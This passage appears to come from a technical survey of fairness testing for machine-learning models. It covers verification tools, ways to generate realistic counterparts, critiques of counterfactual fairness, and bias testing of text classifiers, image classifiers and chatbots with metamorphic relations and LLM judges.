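The count k does not measure how far apart the outcomes are or whether the decision changes. Ten different scores ranging from 0.52 to 0.98 also give k = 10, yet every version of the applicant gets the loan. Scores of 0.05 and 0.95 give only k = 2, although one version gets the loan and the other does not. A bank would want to know the range of scores and whether the decision changes, as well as k.

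The largest k that HyFair reports also comes from a search, so a person with a higher k may exist. Proving that no person exceeds a given k takes k + 1 copies of the network, which soon requires too much computation as k grows. HyFair therefore uses the solver only for pairs, then searches around them with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck.

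### The largest networks certified so far

FairQuant is less precise but faster. It computes a range that is guaranteed to contain the output for every woman in a region, and another for every man. In the hiring network, these ranges are −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to 2.368 for men. Both include 0, so FairQuant can't yet decide whether the region is fair, and it splits the region. For scores of 4 and 5, the ranges are 1.49 to 2.65 for women and 1.0 to 2.36 for men. Both are entirely above 0, so the network hires everyone there, and FairQuant marks 12 of the 30 pairs (40%) as fair. It keeps splitting until it has decided every region or reached a preset limit.

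The largest network in these studies has 10,000 hidden neurons and predicts reoffending from COMPAS data. FairQuant proved it fair for 97.59% of the input space and unfair for 2.40%, in 101 seconds. Kim and colleagues say that an earlier tool, Libra, took several hours on a network with 20 hidden neurons, and that another, DeepGemini, could handle networks with up to about 250.

The number of neurons is a poor guide to how hard a network is to certify, however, as some of their other results show.

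| Data | Input features | Hidden neurons | Time | Proved fair | Proved unfair | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6 | 24 | 0.01 s | 97.27% | 2.72% | 0% |
| COMPAS | 6 | 10,000 | 101 s | 97.59% | 2.40% | 0% |
| Bank marketing | 16 | 300 | 71 s | 87.03% | 0% | 12.96% |
| Census | 13 | 128 | 4 min | 19.12% | 0% | 80.87% |
| German credit | 20 | 50 | 10 s | 32.67% | 0% | 67.33% |

The COMPAS networks have only six input features, which probably helped verification more than the networks' size hindered it. FairQuant left most of the input space undecided for much smaller networks with more features. This is partly due to the chosen settings, under which FairQuant stops splitting a small region once it finds a discriminatory pair there and counts the whole region as undecided.

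FairQuant found discriminatory pairs in all 32 networks it examined, so even the 10,000-neuron result does not prove that no discriminatory input exists. Such a proof may be rare for ordinarily trained networks because they are rarely free of discriminatory pairs. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) instead starts training from networks already proved fair over the entire input space.

Tighter bounds may let these methods verify more networks. In the hiring network, the man's weighted sum at the second unit is always exactly 0.7 higher than the woman's. A method that computes separate ranges for the two copies of the network ignores this fixed difference, so its ranges are wider than necessary. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, track the difference between matching neurons directly and use it to split the problem into smaller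 ones. They tested this on robustness problems, not fairness, and describe verifying such two-copy properties as still "much underexplored".

### What a proof covers

A proof covers only the fairness condition the tester chose. All the tools here keep the unprotected features fixed, so their proofs do not rule out discrimination through proxies. Fairify can also check a stricter condition, under which two people count as similar even if their ages differ by, say, five years. A model that meets the basic condition may still violate the stricter one.

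The proof also applies to the network as the tester wrote it in the constraints, which use exact arithmetic. Huang and colleagues warn that computers round numbers, so the running program can differ slightly from the constraints. This could change a decision when a score is very close to the cut-off.

A bank that cannot get a proof of fairness for everyone can seek one for particular people. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) adjust a network's weights until they can prove that each person in a chosen set gets the same decision as all of their counterparts. Measured unfairness across the whole input space also fell by about 93% on average, but the guarantee covers only the chosen people and their counterparts.

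Another problem with whole-space results is that they cover people who could never apply. The credit data allow more than 435 trillion combinations of features, and FairQuant's percentages weight them all equally. The 2.40% of the COMPAS input space where the network is unfair could therefore contain no real defendants or a large share of them.

A proof that covers every combination of attribute values also holds for the real people among them. But a single discriminatory pair prevents such a proof, even if nobody like that exists. One of the pairs that Biswas and Rajan print describes an 89-year-old who works 59 hours a week. A tester can add constraints that exclude such people, but must first state precisely who counts as unrealistic.

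## Whether the compared individuals are realistic

A generator that changes features independently can produce people who could not exist. Chen and colleagues give the example of a ten-year-old who receives a loan, and they list generating legitimate, natural inputs as an open problem. Changing only the sex of a married man in the census data also produces an inconsistent counterpart, a woman whose relationship is still "husband".

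Both problems can cause false alarms. A network's training data contains few or no ten-year-old borrowers or female husbands, so its decisions about them are largely arbitrary. If a pair that includes such a person gets two different decisions, the tester reports a failure that may never affect a real customer.

An inconsistent counterpart can also hide a bug. Suppose a loan network ignores the sex field but approves husbands who earn at least 30,000 dollars and everyone else only if they earn at least 32,000. It approves a husband who earns 31,000. His counterpart has the sex field changed to female but is still recorded as a husband, so the network approves her too. The test passes, although the network would reject a real wife with the same income.

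Including people who could not exist in the tests makes bugs easier to miss, because fewer of the tests cover realistic people. If 10,000 random pairs all pass but only 2,000 of them are realistic, the tester can rule out failure rates above about 15 in 10,000 for realistic people. If all 10,000 pairs were realistic, the tester could rule out rates above about 3 in 10,000.

### How often a simple flip gives the wrong result

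In *FairLay-ML*, Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024) measured how often these errors occur when a tester changes only the protected attribute. Their tool generates pairs as Themis does and lets a user adjust the counterpart by hand. They used a model that predicts income from the census data, with sex as the protected attribute. They drew 100 generated test cases at random, judged by hand how natural they were, and used adjusted counterparts to decide which results were wrong.

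One of the false alarms involved a Black man who worked 80 hours a week as a cleaner and was recorded as a husband. The model predicted a high income for him and a low one for his counterpart. When the researchers also changed "husband" to "wife" in the counterpart's record, the model predicted a high income for both.

Flipping had a false positive rate of 20.4% and a false negative rate of 27.5%. With 100 cases, these rates correspond to 10 false alarms among 49 pairs without discrimination and 14 missed bugs among 51 pairs with it. Flipping therefore raised 47 alarms, about a fifth of them false.

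The sample is small, with 95% confidence intervals of about 12% to 34% for false positives and 17% to 41% for false negatives. The results also depend on the researchers' judgment of what to adjust, and they cover only one attribute in one dataset. The tool works with simpler models such as decision trees and logistic regressions, so the rates for a deep network may differ.

People may also disagree about what to adjust. Yu and colleagues asked 17 students to change a man's record to a woman's, alter up to seven features, and look for a version that no longer received the favourable prediction. Nine succeeded, with between two and seven changes. Other students reviewed their answers. In all 12 reviews they accepted the new people as possible, but in six they said the new people were too different from the original man. The students also disagreed about whether a separated person could still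 be recorded as a husband or wife.

### Sampling people who resemble the data

Monjezi, Tan and colleagues (2023), who present a search tool called DICE in *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, acknowledge that unrealistic counterparts can cause false positives. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that HyFair can also produce "imaginary" counterparts, because it tries every combination of protected values. One remedy, suggested in the DICE paper, is to write rules that exclude impossible people, such as "nobody below a certain age is married". But someone has to think of each rule, and a dataset with dozens of features may need many.

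LIMI instead learns from the data what people look like. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into an artificial record, and the discriminator tries to tell artificial records from real ones. After training, the generator's records resemble the real data. LIMI then searches among latent vectors instead of changing the features directly:

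1. Generate a million records and get the tested model's decision and score for each.
2. Keep the records on which the model is confident, and balance the numbers of favourable and unfavourable decisions.
3. Fit a flat boundary between the two decisions in the space of latent vectors. This surrogate boundary stands in for the model's real one.
4. Move each random latent vector straight to the surrogate boundary.
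5. Add a point a short distance to either side, in case the real boundary lies there.
6. Turn these three vectors into records and change the protected attribute in each, stopping at the first one whose decision changes.

If the surrogate boundary is w·z + b = 0 and w has length 1, the fourth and fifth steps are

z<sub>0</sub> = z − (w·z + b)w

z<sub>+</sub> = z<sub>0</sub> + 0.3w and z<sub>−</sub> = z<sub>0</sub> − 0.3w

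If w = (0.6, 0.8), b = −1 and the starting vector z is (2, 1), then w·z + b is 1, so LIMI moves to (1.4, 0.2) and also tries (1.58, 0.44) and (1.22, −0.04). This takes one calculation instead of the many steps a gradient search needs.

*Latent Imitator* scores naturalness from 0 to 100% by comparing the generated records with the original data. Half of the score depends on the distribution of each feature, and half on the relationships between pairs of features. Across seven combinations of dataset and attribute, its tool, LIMI, averaged 81%. ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair each averaged about 69%, while Aequitas, ExpGA and SG averaged between 49% and 58%. The paper's headline gain of 19.65% is LIMI's lead, in percentage points, over the average of the other six tools. Its lead over the best of them, NeuronFair, is about 12 points.

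This extra realism did not reduce the number of discriminatory inputs found. In one-hour tests of neural networks, LIMI found about 150,000 on average, three times as many as ExpGA. The surrogate boundary helped LIMI find them. On census data, a version of LIMI that tested only points on this boundary found 56,637 on average, compared with 8,418 when the researchers replaced the fitted boundary with a random one.

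The naturalness score describes a whole collection of records, so a collection can score well and still contain a ten-year-old borrower. LIMI also creates each counterpart by changing only the protected attribute, so it doesn't solve the "husband" problem. The LIMI researchers point out that protected attributes are only weakly correlated with other features in their data, with an average correlation of 0.09 for the census records. But an average over many features can hide a strong link to one of them, such as the link between sex and being recorded as a husband.

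### Matching the members of two groups

FlipTest, the method of Black and colleagues, deals with the counterpart directly. Instead of changing a woman's sex in her record, it matches her with a man through optimal transport, which pairs the members of two groups so that the average cost is as small as possible:

minimize (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> c(x<sub>i</sub>, f(x<sub>i</sub>))

Here f(x<sub>i</sub>) is the man matched with woman x<sub>i</sub>, and the cost c measures how different the two are. Black and colleagues calculate c by adding up the differences between the pair's features and squaring the total.

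Suppose three women have incomes of 28,000, 32,000 and 40,000 dollars, and three men have incomes of 31,000, 36,000 and 45,000. The man closest to the second woman is the one with 31,000, but matching her with him leaves the first woman with a man who earns at least 36,000. With incomes in thousands, the squared differences then add up to at least 1 + 64 + 25 = 90. Matching both groups in order of income gives 9 + 16 + 25 = 50, the lowest possible total.

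Exact matching is slow for large groups and can change a great deal from one sample to the next. Black and colleagues therefore approximate it with a GAN whose generator G takes a real woman's record and produces a man's. Training minimizes

L<sub>G</sub> = (1/n) Σ D(G(x)) + (λ/n) Σ c(x, G(x))

The discriminator D learns to give artificial-looking men high values, so the first term favors realistic men. The second term keeps each man close to the woman he is matched with, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The men used in the test are artificial, although as a group they should resemble the real men.

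Black and colleagues use the term "flipset" for the women who receive a different decision from their match. A report then ranks the features by how much these women differ from their matches, with separate rankings for those who did better than their match and those who did worse.

To test the method, Black and colleagues built a biased model from Chicago police data. The model predicted who would be involved in a shooting using only age and the number of drug arrests, which was correlated with race. Of the 3,683 Black people it marked as high risk, 1,290 had white matches marked as low risk. Of the 37,877 Black people it marked as low risk, only four had white matches marked as high risk. Changing a race field would not have revealed this bias, because the model did not use race. FlipTest's report correctly identified drug arrests as the source.

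They also compared FlipTest with the causal model that Kusner and colleagues built for law school applicants. The flipset contained 811 people when the counterparts came from the causal model and 835 when they came from FlipTest, and everyone in both flipsets did worse than their counterpart. FlipTest thus reached nearly the same result without needing a causal model.

The GAN's approximation adds some error. In the synthetic hiring data described earlier, with 10,000 men and 10,000 women, the model hired 30% of the women and 27% of the men. FlipTest found 1,215 women who did better than their match and 715 who did worse, a difference of 500. With exact matching, the difference would have equalled the gap in hires, about 300. When Black and colleagues matched two identical populations as a check, they still found 315 differences.

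Some of the differences may also be justified. In the income example, a network that lends to everyone who earns at least 30,000 dollars refuses the woman who earns 28,000 and approves her match, who earns 31,000, although it treats people with equal incomes equally. Whether this is bias depends on whether income is a good reason for the decision. Black and colleagues therefore treat a flipset as a starting point for investigation.

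### Using causal relations between features

CausalFT, the search add-on by Du and Chen described earlier, has to find the unprotected feature most closely tied to the protected attribute. It first estimates a graph of which features affect which others, using a standard method called LiNGAM that assumes linear effects. It then looks at the features that the protected attribute s affects directly, and scores each feature f by

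θ × average of |P(y | do(s = α)) − P(y | do(f = β))|

The average runs over the possible values α and β, and y is the outcome in the training data. "Do" means setting a feature to a value instead of observing it, and θ is the estimated strength of the link between the two features. For race in the law school data, admission test results scored 4.75, and the next feature scored 2.29.

During the search, the two people may also differ in the highest-scoring feature, so some of the resulting pairs are invalid under the usual definition. Du and Chen say about 24% of pairs were invalid, although their detailed counts imply between 13% and 23%. CausalFT repaired about 81% of the invalid pairs by finding a suitable partner in the test data.

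The gains are often small. In a six-layer network trained on census data, with sex as the protected attribute, the share of tests that revealed discrimination rose from 29.1% to 30.1% for ADF and from 24.1% to 26.2% for SG, but fell from 33.3% to 31.6% for EIDIG.

Despite its name, CausalFT does not produce causally adjusted counterparts. Each final pair includes a real record, which largely rules out impossible combinations of the other features, but a real husband's record can still be paired with a copy that lists the sex as female and the relationship as "husband".

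Du and Chen place no restrictions on how the protected attribute may combine with other features, because such restrictions could themselves be discriminatory. Their example is a very talented student who graduates from university unusually young. This is a good objection to strict realism filters in general, because a filter that removes rare combinations also removes real people with unusual lives. A model trained on few people like them may treat them especially badly.

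*TabChange* (Dahal and Kacker, 2026) can also adjust the counterpart's other features to fit the changed protected attribute. Dahal and Kacker observe that even generators designed to produce realistic people create the counterpart by changing only that attribute. TabChange measures how strongly the protected attribute is associated with the other features. If the association is weak, it changes only the attribute. If the association is strong, it trains one network to compress each record into a code from which another network cannot predict the attribute. It then rebuilds the record from this code and the new attribute value. When the attribute is sex, this can change "husband" to "wife" while leaving most other features the same.

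TabChange was compared with two other generative methods by the share of counterparts that were both natural and closer to the original person than the other methods' versions. It did better in 8 of 11 tests that changed one attribute and 3 of 4 that changed several. But it learns from correlations, so it may adjust a feature that merely tends to accompany the attribute.

### Whether a person has a counterpart of another race or sex

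Dahal and Kacker say that when a tester changes the sex of an executive, the new person should have an occupation that reflects the same education and ambition. This assumes there is a definite answer to what the same person would be like with a different sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that this assumption is mistaken.

They discuss a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments because women applied more often to competitive ones. With S for sex, D for department and A for admission, a causal model of this has two equations:

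D = f(S)

A = g(S, D)

To find the direct effect of sex, a researcher changes S in the second equation while holding D fixed. This requires modularity, the assumption that each equation describes a mechanism that can change without affecting the others.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex as a social category does not meet this requirement. The model treats sex as a physical trait that causes social facts, such as which subjects women choose. In their view, many of these supposed effects are part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society. If a researcher removes them, what remains lacks the social meaning that makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong.

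Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, make a similar argument about race. If races do not exist, they argue, there is nothing to change. If race is a social construct, it cannot be varied separately from the injustices that give the category its purpose. Counterfactual fairness therefore seems to require race to be a biological attribute, a view they reject as scientifically outdated. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that treating race as a fixed personal attribute can play down the role of institutions in producing unfair results.

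The objection also makes it hard to decide how much of a person's record to change. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) points out that race probably affects almost everything researchers measure later in a person's life, and asks whether a counterpart should reflect all of it. A tester who changes only the race field creates a counterpart whose history may be typical of another group. But if the tester also changes schooling, neighbourhood and income, little of the original applicant may remain.

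The best reply is that a test of causal discrimination makes a claim about the model, not about society. Monjezi and colleagues, for example, define discrimination as a property of the function that a network computes. To check for it, the tester changes the value in one field and runs the network again. This intervention is well defined and does not require anyone to imagine a woman as a man. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves illustrate the direct effect by imagining that every applicant has to write "male" on the form, and then "female".

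This reply holds for the condition the bank chose, and it changes the interpretation of some FairLay-ML results. The model's prediction for the cleaner did depend on the sex field, so it violated that condition. The alarm was false only as a prediction of how the model would treat a real woman in similar circumstances.

But the reply works only for the narrow test, which misses discrimination through proxies. A tester who adjusts other features to detect this discrimination has to decide which of them should change along with sex, and the objection applies again. FlipTest needs no causal answer because it looks only for statistical patterns between groups, but it cannot show that a person's sex caused the decision.

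Hu and Kohler-Hausmann can also reply that the narrow test does not explain why failing it matters. A network whose decisions changed with an applicant's shoe size would fail the same test applied to shoe size. The bank's reason for prohibiting dependence on sex while tolerating dependence on shoe size has to come from an account of what sex means in society.

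## Testing systems that read text, see images or generate language

The tests described so far change a field in a table, but a film review or a photograph has no field for sex. In a review, a person's sex shows in their name, in pronouns and in words such as "guy" or "sister", all of which have to change together. In a photograph, it shows in patterns spread over thousands of pixels. The tester must therefore create a version of the input with the person's sex changed before comparing the model's outputs, and a mistake in that version can look like a bias bug in the model.

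Comparing the outputs can be hard too. A sentiment classifier labels each text as positive, negative or neutral, so its outputs are easy to compare, but two chatbot answers rarely match word for word even when they are equally helpful.

### Changing the words

The simplest way to make text pairs is to fill in templates. *BiasFinder* (Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes one such collection, the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which has 8,640 sentences built from 11 templates. One template is "*person* feels *emotion*". The first slot takes a first name common among African Americans or European Americans, or a phrase such as "my daughter" or "my son". The second takes one of 20 words for anger, fear, joy or sadness. Nothing else in the sentence varies, so a failure is easy to interpret. But a classifier that handles these short sentences fairly may still fail on real reviews, which are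 longer and messier.

A grammar produces more variety. It is a set of rules for building sentences, for example that a sentence consists of a person, a verb and an object, and that a person can be "the farmer", "the CEO" or "the Hindu person". A program that chooses among the rules at random can generate a very large number of sentences. Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay (2020), in *ASTRAEA*, used grammars to test 18 language systems. This is one of their pairs in full:

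> The CEO feels enraged.
>
> The cleaner feels enraged.

Both sentences are plainly negative, but in January 2021 Google's commercial sentiment service scored the first −0.7 (negative) and the second 0.6 (positive). Although occupation is often not a legally protected attribute, the tester here requires that it not affect the sentiment.

Grammars can also test other language tasks, such as working out who a pronoun refers to. In one pair of sentences, a farmer is passing by, and then "he" or "she" tells a baker that a document was signed. The AllenNLP system linked "he" to the farmer, but when the pronoun was "she", it linked the farmer to the baker instead.

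ASTRAEA first generates tests at random from its grammar. It then finds words that appear in unusually many failures, such as a particular occupation, and uses them more often. This raised the failure rate by a factor of 1.6. In total, about 102,000 of 573,000 tests failed, or 18%. As with the searches on tables, the 18% doesn't estimate how often the systems treat ordinary text unfairly.

Srinivasan and Abdel (2025) argue in *GenFair* that template and grammar methods often miss biases tied to a combination of attributes, such as one that affects only Muslim women.

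BiasFinder starts from real text instead. It finds a person in a review and turns every reference to that person into a slot. In one review, Jake fails to notice a danger despite "his" knowledge of the outdoors, and in the next sentence "he" enters a mine shaft. To turn Jake into Julia, the tool must change the name and both pronouns. It uses one language program to find names and another to identify which words refer to the same person. These programs make mistakes, so for tests of gender bias, BiasFinder discards any review in which it finds more than one person.

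The tool fills the slots with the 30 most common American names used only for men and the 30 most common used only for women. It uses names from one country because names can also indicate where a person comes from, and changing that could cause a failure unrelated to sex. When testing for occupation bias, it first removes adjectives so that "race car driver" does not become "race car secretary".

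Asyrofi and colleagues used BiasFinder to test ten sentiment classifiers, which were trained on film reviews or tweets and were 83% to 95% accurate. BiasFinder found more failing pairs than the Equity Evaluation Corpus or an earlier tool called MT-NLP, and human raters judged its texts more fluent than MT-NLP's.

The number of failing pairs can exaggerate gender bias, however. A review with one name slot has 60 versions, 30 with men's names and 30 with women's, which make 900 pairs of a man and a woman. Suppose the classifier labels every version positive except the one about a woman called Hazel. That version forms a failing pair with each of the 30 men's versions, so the tool reports 30 failures for gender bias. But the classifier gave the other 29 women's versions the same label as the men's, so the cause may be something about the word "Hazel". Comparing the women's versions with one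 another would show that only Hazel's was labelled differently.

Asyrofi and colleagues call their condition counterfactual fairness, but they change only the words related to the attribute. This makes it a test of causal discrimination, which a classifier would pass even if it gave lower scores to the way one group tends to write.

### Changing a face

For images, the tester needs a program that changes the attribute and leaves everything else alone. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Testing of Deep Image Classification with Adequacy Metrics*, call their tool DeepFAIT. It uses CycleGAN, a pair of image generators trained together. One generator, T<sub>A→B</sub>, turns faces from group A into faces from group B, and the other does the reverse. Training tries to reduce three kinds of error:

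- realism: a second network can tell the generated faces from real faces in group B
- identity: the generated face differs from the original, pixel by pixel
- cycle consistency: converting the face to group B and back does not restore the original

The cycle error is the average size of

T<sub>B→A</sub>(T<sub>A→B</sub>(x)) − x

and DeepFAIT gives it ten times the weight of the realism error. The identity error gets five times the weight. To keep one attribute from changing with another, the researchers trained the race converter on images of people of the same sex, and the sex converter on images of people of the same race.

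These errors check the quality of the counterparts only indirectly. If the women in the training photographs smile more often than the men, a generator can lower its realism error by adding smiles to the women it produces. A classifier that reacts to smiles would then appear to react to sex.

Researchers used DeepFAIT on two face classifiers, one that names celebrities and one that estimates age. In one experiment, they made 40 variants of the celebrity classifier by slightly altering its weights or neurons. The variants were almost equally accurate, at 94% to 97%, but differed much more in how often their prediction stayed the same after the face's sex was changed, from 64% to 89% of test images.

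Probably not all of these changes are bias bugs. The classifier's task is to name the person in the picture. If a program edits a photograph of a male actor to make him look like a woman, the result may no longer look like him, so a different name may be reasonable. Age estimation is a better test, provided the edit does not make the face look older or younger, because a person's sex should not affect the estimate.

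Newer image editors follow written instructions. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) uses one to change the visible sex characteristics of a face. The editor is a diffusion model, which produces an image by gradually removing noise, and the researchers did not have to retrain it. They filtered the edited images using guidelines based on ten facial attributes, checking that the intended features had changed correctly and the rest of the face had stayed the same.

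People can also check edited images for side effects. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026), which studied image editors rather than classifiers, raters compared 500 edited portraits with the originals. They scored from 1 to 5 whether the requested edit had worked and whether skin tone, race, gender or age had changed unintentionally. A fairness tester could use the same questions to reject bad counterparts before running the classifier.

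### Comparing free-text answers

Language models that generate text, such as those behind chatbots, make the oracle problem worse because a question can have many good answers. Testers deal with this through metamorphic testing. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers 93 studies of the method. The tester writes a source prompt, changes it to make a follow-up prompt, and states a metamorphic relation, a rule that the two answers should satisfy. Answers that break the rule indicate a fault, even if nobody knows the ideal answer to either prompt. The paired loan tests use the same method, with the rule that the two decisions must be equal.

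Equality is too strict for free text. An earlier framework called METAL passed a pair only if the two answers were identical or one contained the other. When Romero-Arjona, Parejo and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Fair*, applied a string comparison of this kind to their own data, every pair failed. They therefore gave most of their answers to another language model, the judge. If x and x′ are the prompts and f is the tested model, the judge J reads all four texts and returns a verdict:

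J(x, x′, f(x), f(x′)) = biased, unbiased, indeterminable or invalid

Meta-Fair has 14 relations. Ten use a judge, and in the other four the model must give an answer that a simple rule can compare, such as a score or a ranking. GPT-4o mini generated the prompts, which covered gender, sexual orientation, religion, socioeconomic status and physical appearance. The researchers ran 3,350 pairs on each of 11 models, and 29% of the 36,850 results counted as biased. The rate ranged from 21% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 47% for Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model.

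It varied far more between relations. The last column here gives the share of valid biased verdicts that human reviewers upheld in a sample.

| What changes between the prompts | What the tester compares | Counted as biased | Upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an engineer" becomes "a Catholic engineer" | Skills the model lists | 42% | 98% |
| Khadija becomes Teresa | Advice on starting a business | 14% | 87% |
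| The prompt now states that an agender person is asking | Advice on stress | 7% | 89% |
| "a family" becomes "a poor family" | What a child dreams of becoming | 85% | 100% |
| A homeless person becomes a landlord | Reliability score from 1 to 5 | 3% | 92% |
| Red hair becomes black hair | Yes or no: more likely to succeed in business? | 20% | 100% |
| A gay leader becomes a lesbian leader | Ranking of nine leadership styles | 32% | 100% |

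The overall figure of 29% therefore depends on the mix of relations. It would be 24% without sentence completion, the relation about what a child dreams of. The rule for scores is also lenient, because it counts a pair as biased only if the scores differ by at least 3. A model that rates the landlord's reliability at 5 and the homeless person's at 3 passes.

Three of the relations use a different design. In one, the model first answers a question about a good bisexual software developer. The tester then shows the model this answer and asks, yes or no, whether it also suits software developers in general. This avoids comparing two answers that may differ by chance. But a model too weak to judge whether an answer suits a question could fail without being biased. Llama 3.2 1B failed 92% of the tests of the relation in this example, while the larger Llama 3.1 8B failed 2%. The three relations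 account for 42% of the failures of Llama 3.2 1B.

### How far to trust the judge

Romero-Arjona and colleagues checked several candidate judges against people. Two of the researchers labelled 470 pairs of answers from Llama 3 8B, and the labels were then compared with each judge's verdicts. Precision is the share of a judge's biased verdicts that the human labels support, and recall is the share of the biased pairs that the judge finds. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of biased pairs a judge would report for each one that people found. These are the results for the seven relations in which the judge compares two answers:

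| Judge | Precision | Recall | Pairs reported per truly biased pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 1.00 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.61 | 0.86 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.5 |

The same answers from the same model would therefore get a bias rate nearly five times as high from one judge as from another, so a bias rate is hard to interpret without knowing which judge produced it. Repeating the judgment doesn't guard against errors, since Gemini gave the same verdict on all three attempts for every pair, including the ones it got wrong.

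Comparing the two answers clearly helps the judge. Llama 3.3 70B's recall fell from 0.67 to 0.20 when it was given only the answer to the changed prompt. An answer that recommends cooking to Isabella looks harmless until it is compared with the answer for William, which recommends fiction writing and outdoor photography.

Llama 3.3 70B did best overall and became the only judge in the main experiment. To check its verdicts, two people reviewed 670 of the pairs that the tests had counted as biased. Meta-Fair's headline precision of 92% comes from this review, but the figure excludes 86 pairs that the reviewers called invalid because the prompts were flawed or the model had not answered properly. With those pairs included, the reviewers confirmed bias in about 80% of the 670 pairs. They did not check any pairs that had passed, so the review cannot show how many biased pairs the tests missed.

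A judge does better with a narrower question. In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as whether farmers or politicians are more dishonest. GPT-4o mini then judged only whether each answer picked a group, agreed with the claim or offered an explanation for it. It agreed with human reviewers on 406 of 420 answers (96.7%). This task is much easier than deciding whether two lists of advice differ unfairly, so the higher agreement does not show that GPT-4o mini is the better judge.

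### Unequal treatment, stereotypes and refusals

These studies use the word "bias" for different faults. One is unequal treatment, where the model gives one user worse help than another. For example, an applicant might get worse advice because of her name, even if the advice never mentions women. Another is stereotyped content, where the output contains demeaning or unfounded statements about a group, whoever is asking.

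Meta-Fair's results differ widely between unequal treatment and generalizations about groups. Its closest test of unequal treatment tells the model who is asking, and only 1% of results on that test counted as biased for both o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. On sentence completion, which mainly elicits generalizations about groups, the figures were 84% for o3-mini and 76% for Gemini. A company that deploys a model to advise customers would learn more from the unequal-treatment results than from either model's overall rate.

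Salimian and colleagues test stereotyped content. Their relations keep the two groups in the question and change its wording. Four of the six put a sentence in front, for example one that calls the question a hypothetical scenario. The other two reverse the trait ("less intelligent" for "more intelligent") or swap the order of the groups. The relation is that a model which gives an unbiased answer to the original question should also give one to the reworded question. They tested six models on 385 questions and measured what they call bias resiliency, the percentage of questions with no biased answer:

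resiliency = (1 − biased answers / questions) × 100

| Model | Original questions | Average over the six rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.4 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.3 | 53.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.1 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33.0 | 29.4 |

The average falls of 1.7 to 9.4 points are modest, and only 13 of the 36 combinations of model and rewording showed a statistically significant fall. The largest fall came from adding a related sentence from a general question-answering dataset, which cut the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 61.3 to 33.8. GPT-4o mini at first declined to say which sex is lazier, but chose men when one such sentence, about men and women both being degraded, was added in front. Swapping the order of the groups had no significant effect on any model.

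GPT-4.1 mini has the lowest score and the three-billion-parameter Llama the highest, which would be surprising if the score measured how prejudiced a model is. Refusals may be part of the explanation, because they count as unbiased and a model that refused every question would score 100. The judge also counts any explanation in answer to a "why" question as biased. One question asked why Native Americans have more sexually transmitted diseases than Pacific Islanders. Llama 3.1 8B first refused, then, after a sentence about academic curiosity, answered by citing poverty and poor access to health care. The study counts this answer as biased, although the model blamed circumstances rather than the people. The model did, however, accept the question's premise without checking it.

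Meta-Fair treats a pair as invalid if either answer is a refusal. This is sensible when the model refuses both prompts. But if a model answers a question about starting a business for a Christian and refuses the same question for a Muslim, the test would discard this clearly unequal treatment. To catch it, a tester has to record refusals separately and compare their rates between groups.

### When the answer should change

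Meta-Fair's judge assumes that a demographic change never justifies a different answer. This is reasonable for a question about an engineer's skills, but not for every question. A man and a woman who ask which cancer screenings they need should get different lists, because the same list would be bad advice for one of them.

Several of the invalid pairs that Romero-Arjona and colleagues found are of this kind. In one pair, the model had to rank religious texts from a Christian perspective and then from a Jewish one, and the rankings should differ because the two religions value the texts differently. Adding "from a Taoist perspective" to a request for personal development tips also makes it a request for different content. Names caused a related problem when prompts mentioned Krishna or Moses, because some models treated the name as the religious figure's rather than an ordinary person's.

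Sentence completion is a harder case. Reviewers upheld every valid verdict of bias they checked for that relation, but they counted as bias any assumption the attribute had influenced. If children from poor families do tend to name different dream jobs, a completion that reflects this could be an accurate generalization, a harmful stereotype or both. It is unclear from the prompt whether the user wants a description of society or a guess about one child.

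The same conflict arises for image generators. Developers sometimes instruct them to show people of varied race and sex, which can be wrong for a picture of a real historical event. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) measures diversity and accuracy together. A face classifier estimates the race and gender of every face in the generated pictures, and the researchers compare that mix with the documented mix for the people depicted. An image can score well for diversity and badly for accuracy. The scores depend on the classifier, which makes errors and has only seven racial groups and two genders.

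A tester can handle such cases by writing down, before running the model, what the answer is allowed to depend on. A metamorphic relation can require a predictable change instead of equal answers, as Zheng and colleagues explain in their survey. For the screening question, the relation could require the advice on cervical and prostate cancer to match the user's anatomy, while the advice on bowel cancer, the level of detail and the tone stay the same. This takes more work for each prompt, and someone with medical knowledge has to write the rule.

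### Bias from retrieved documents

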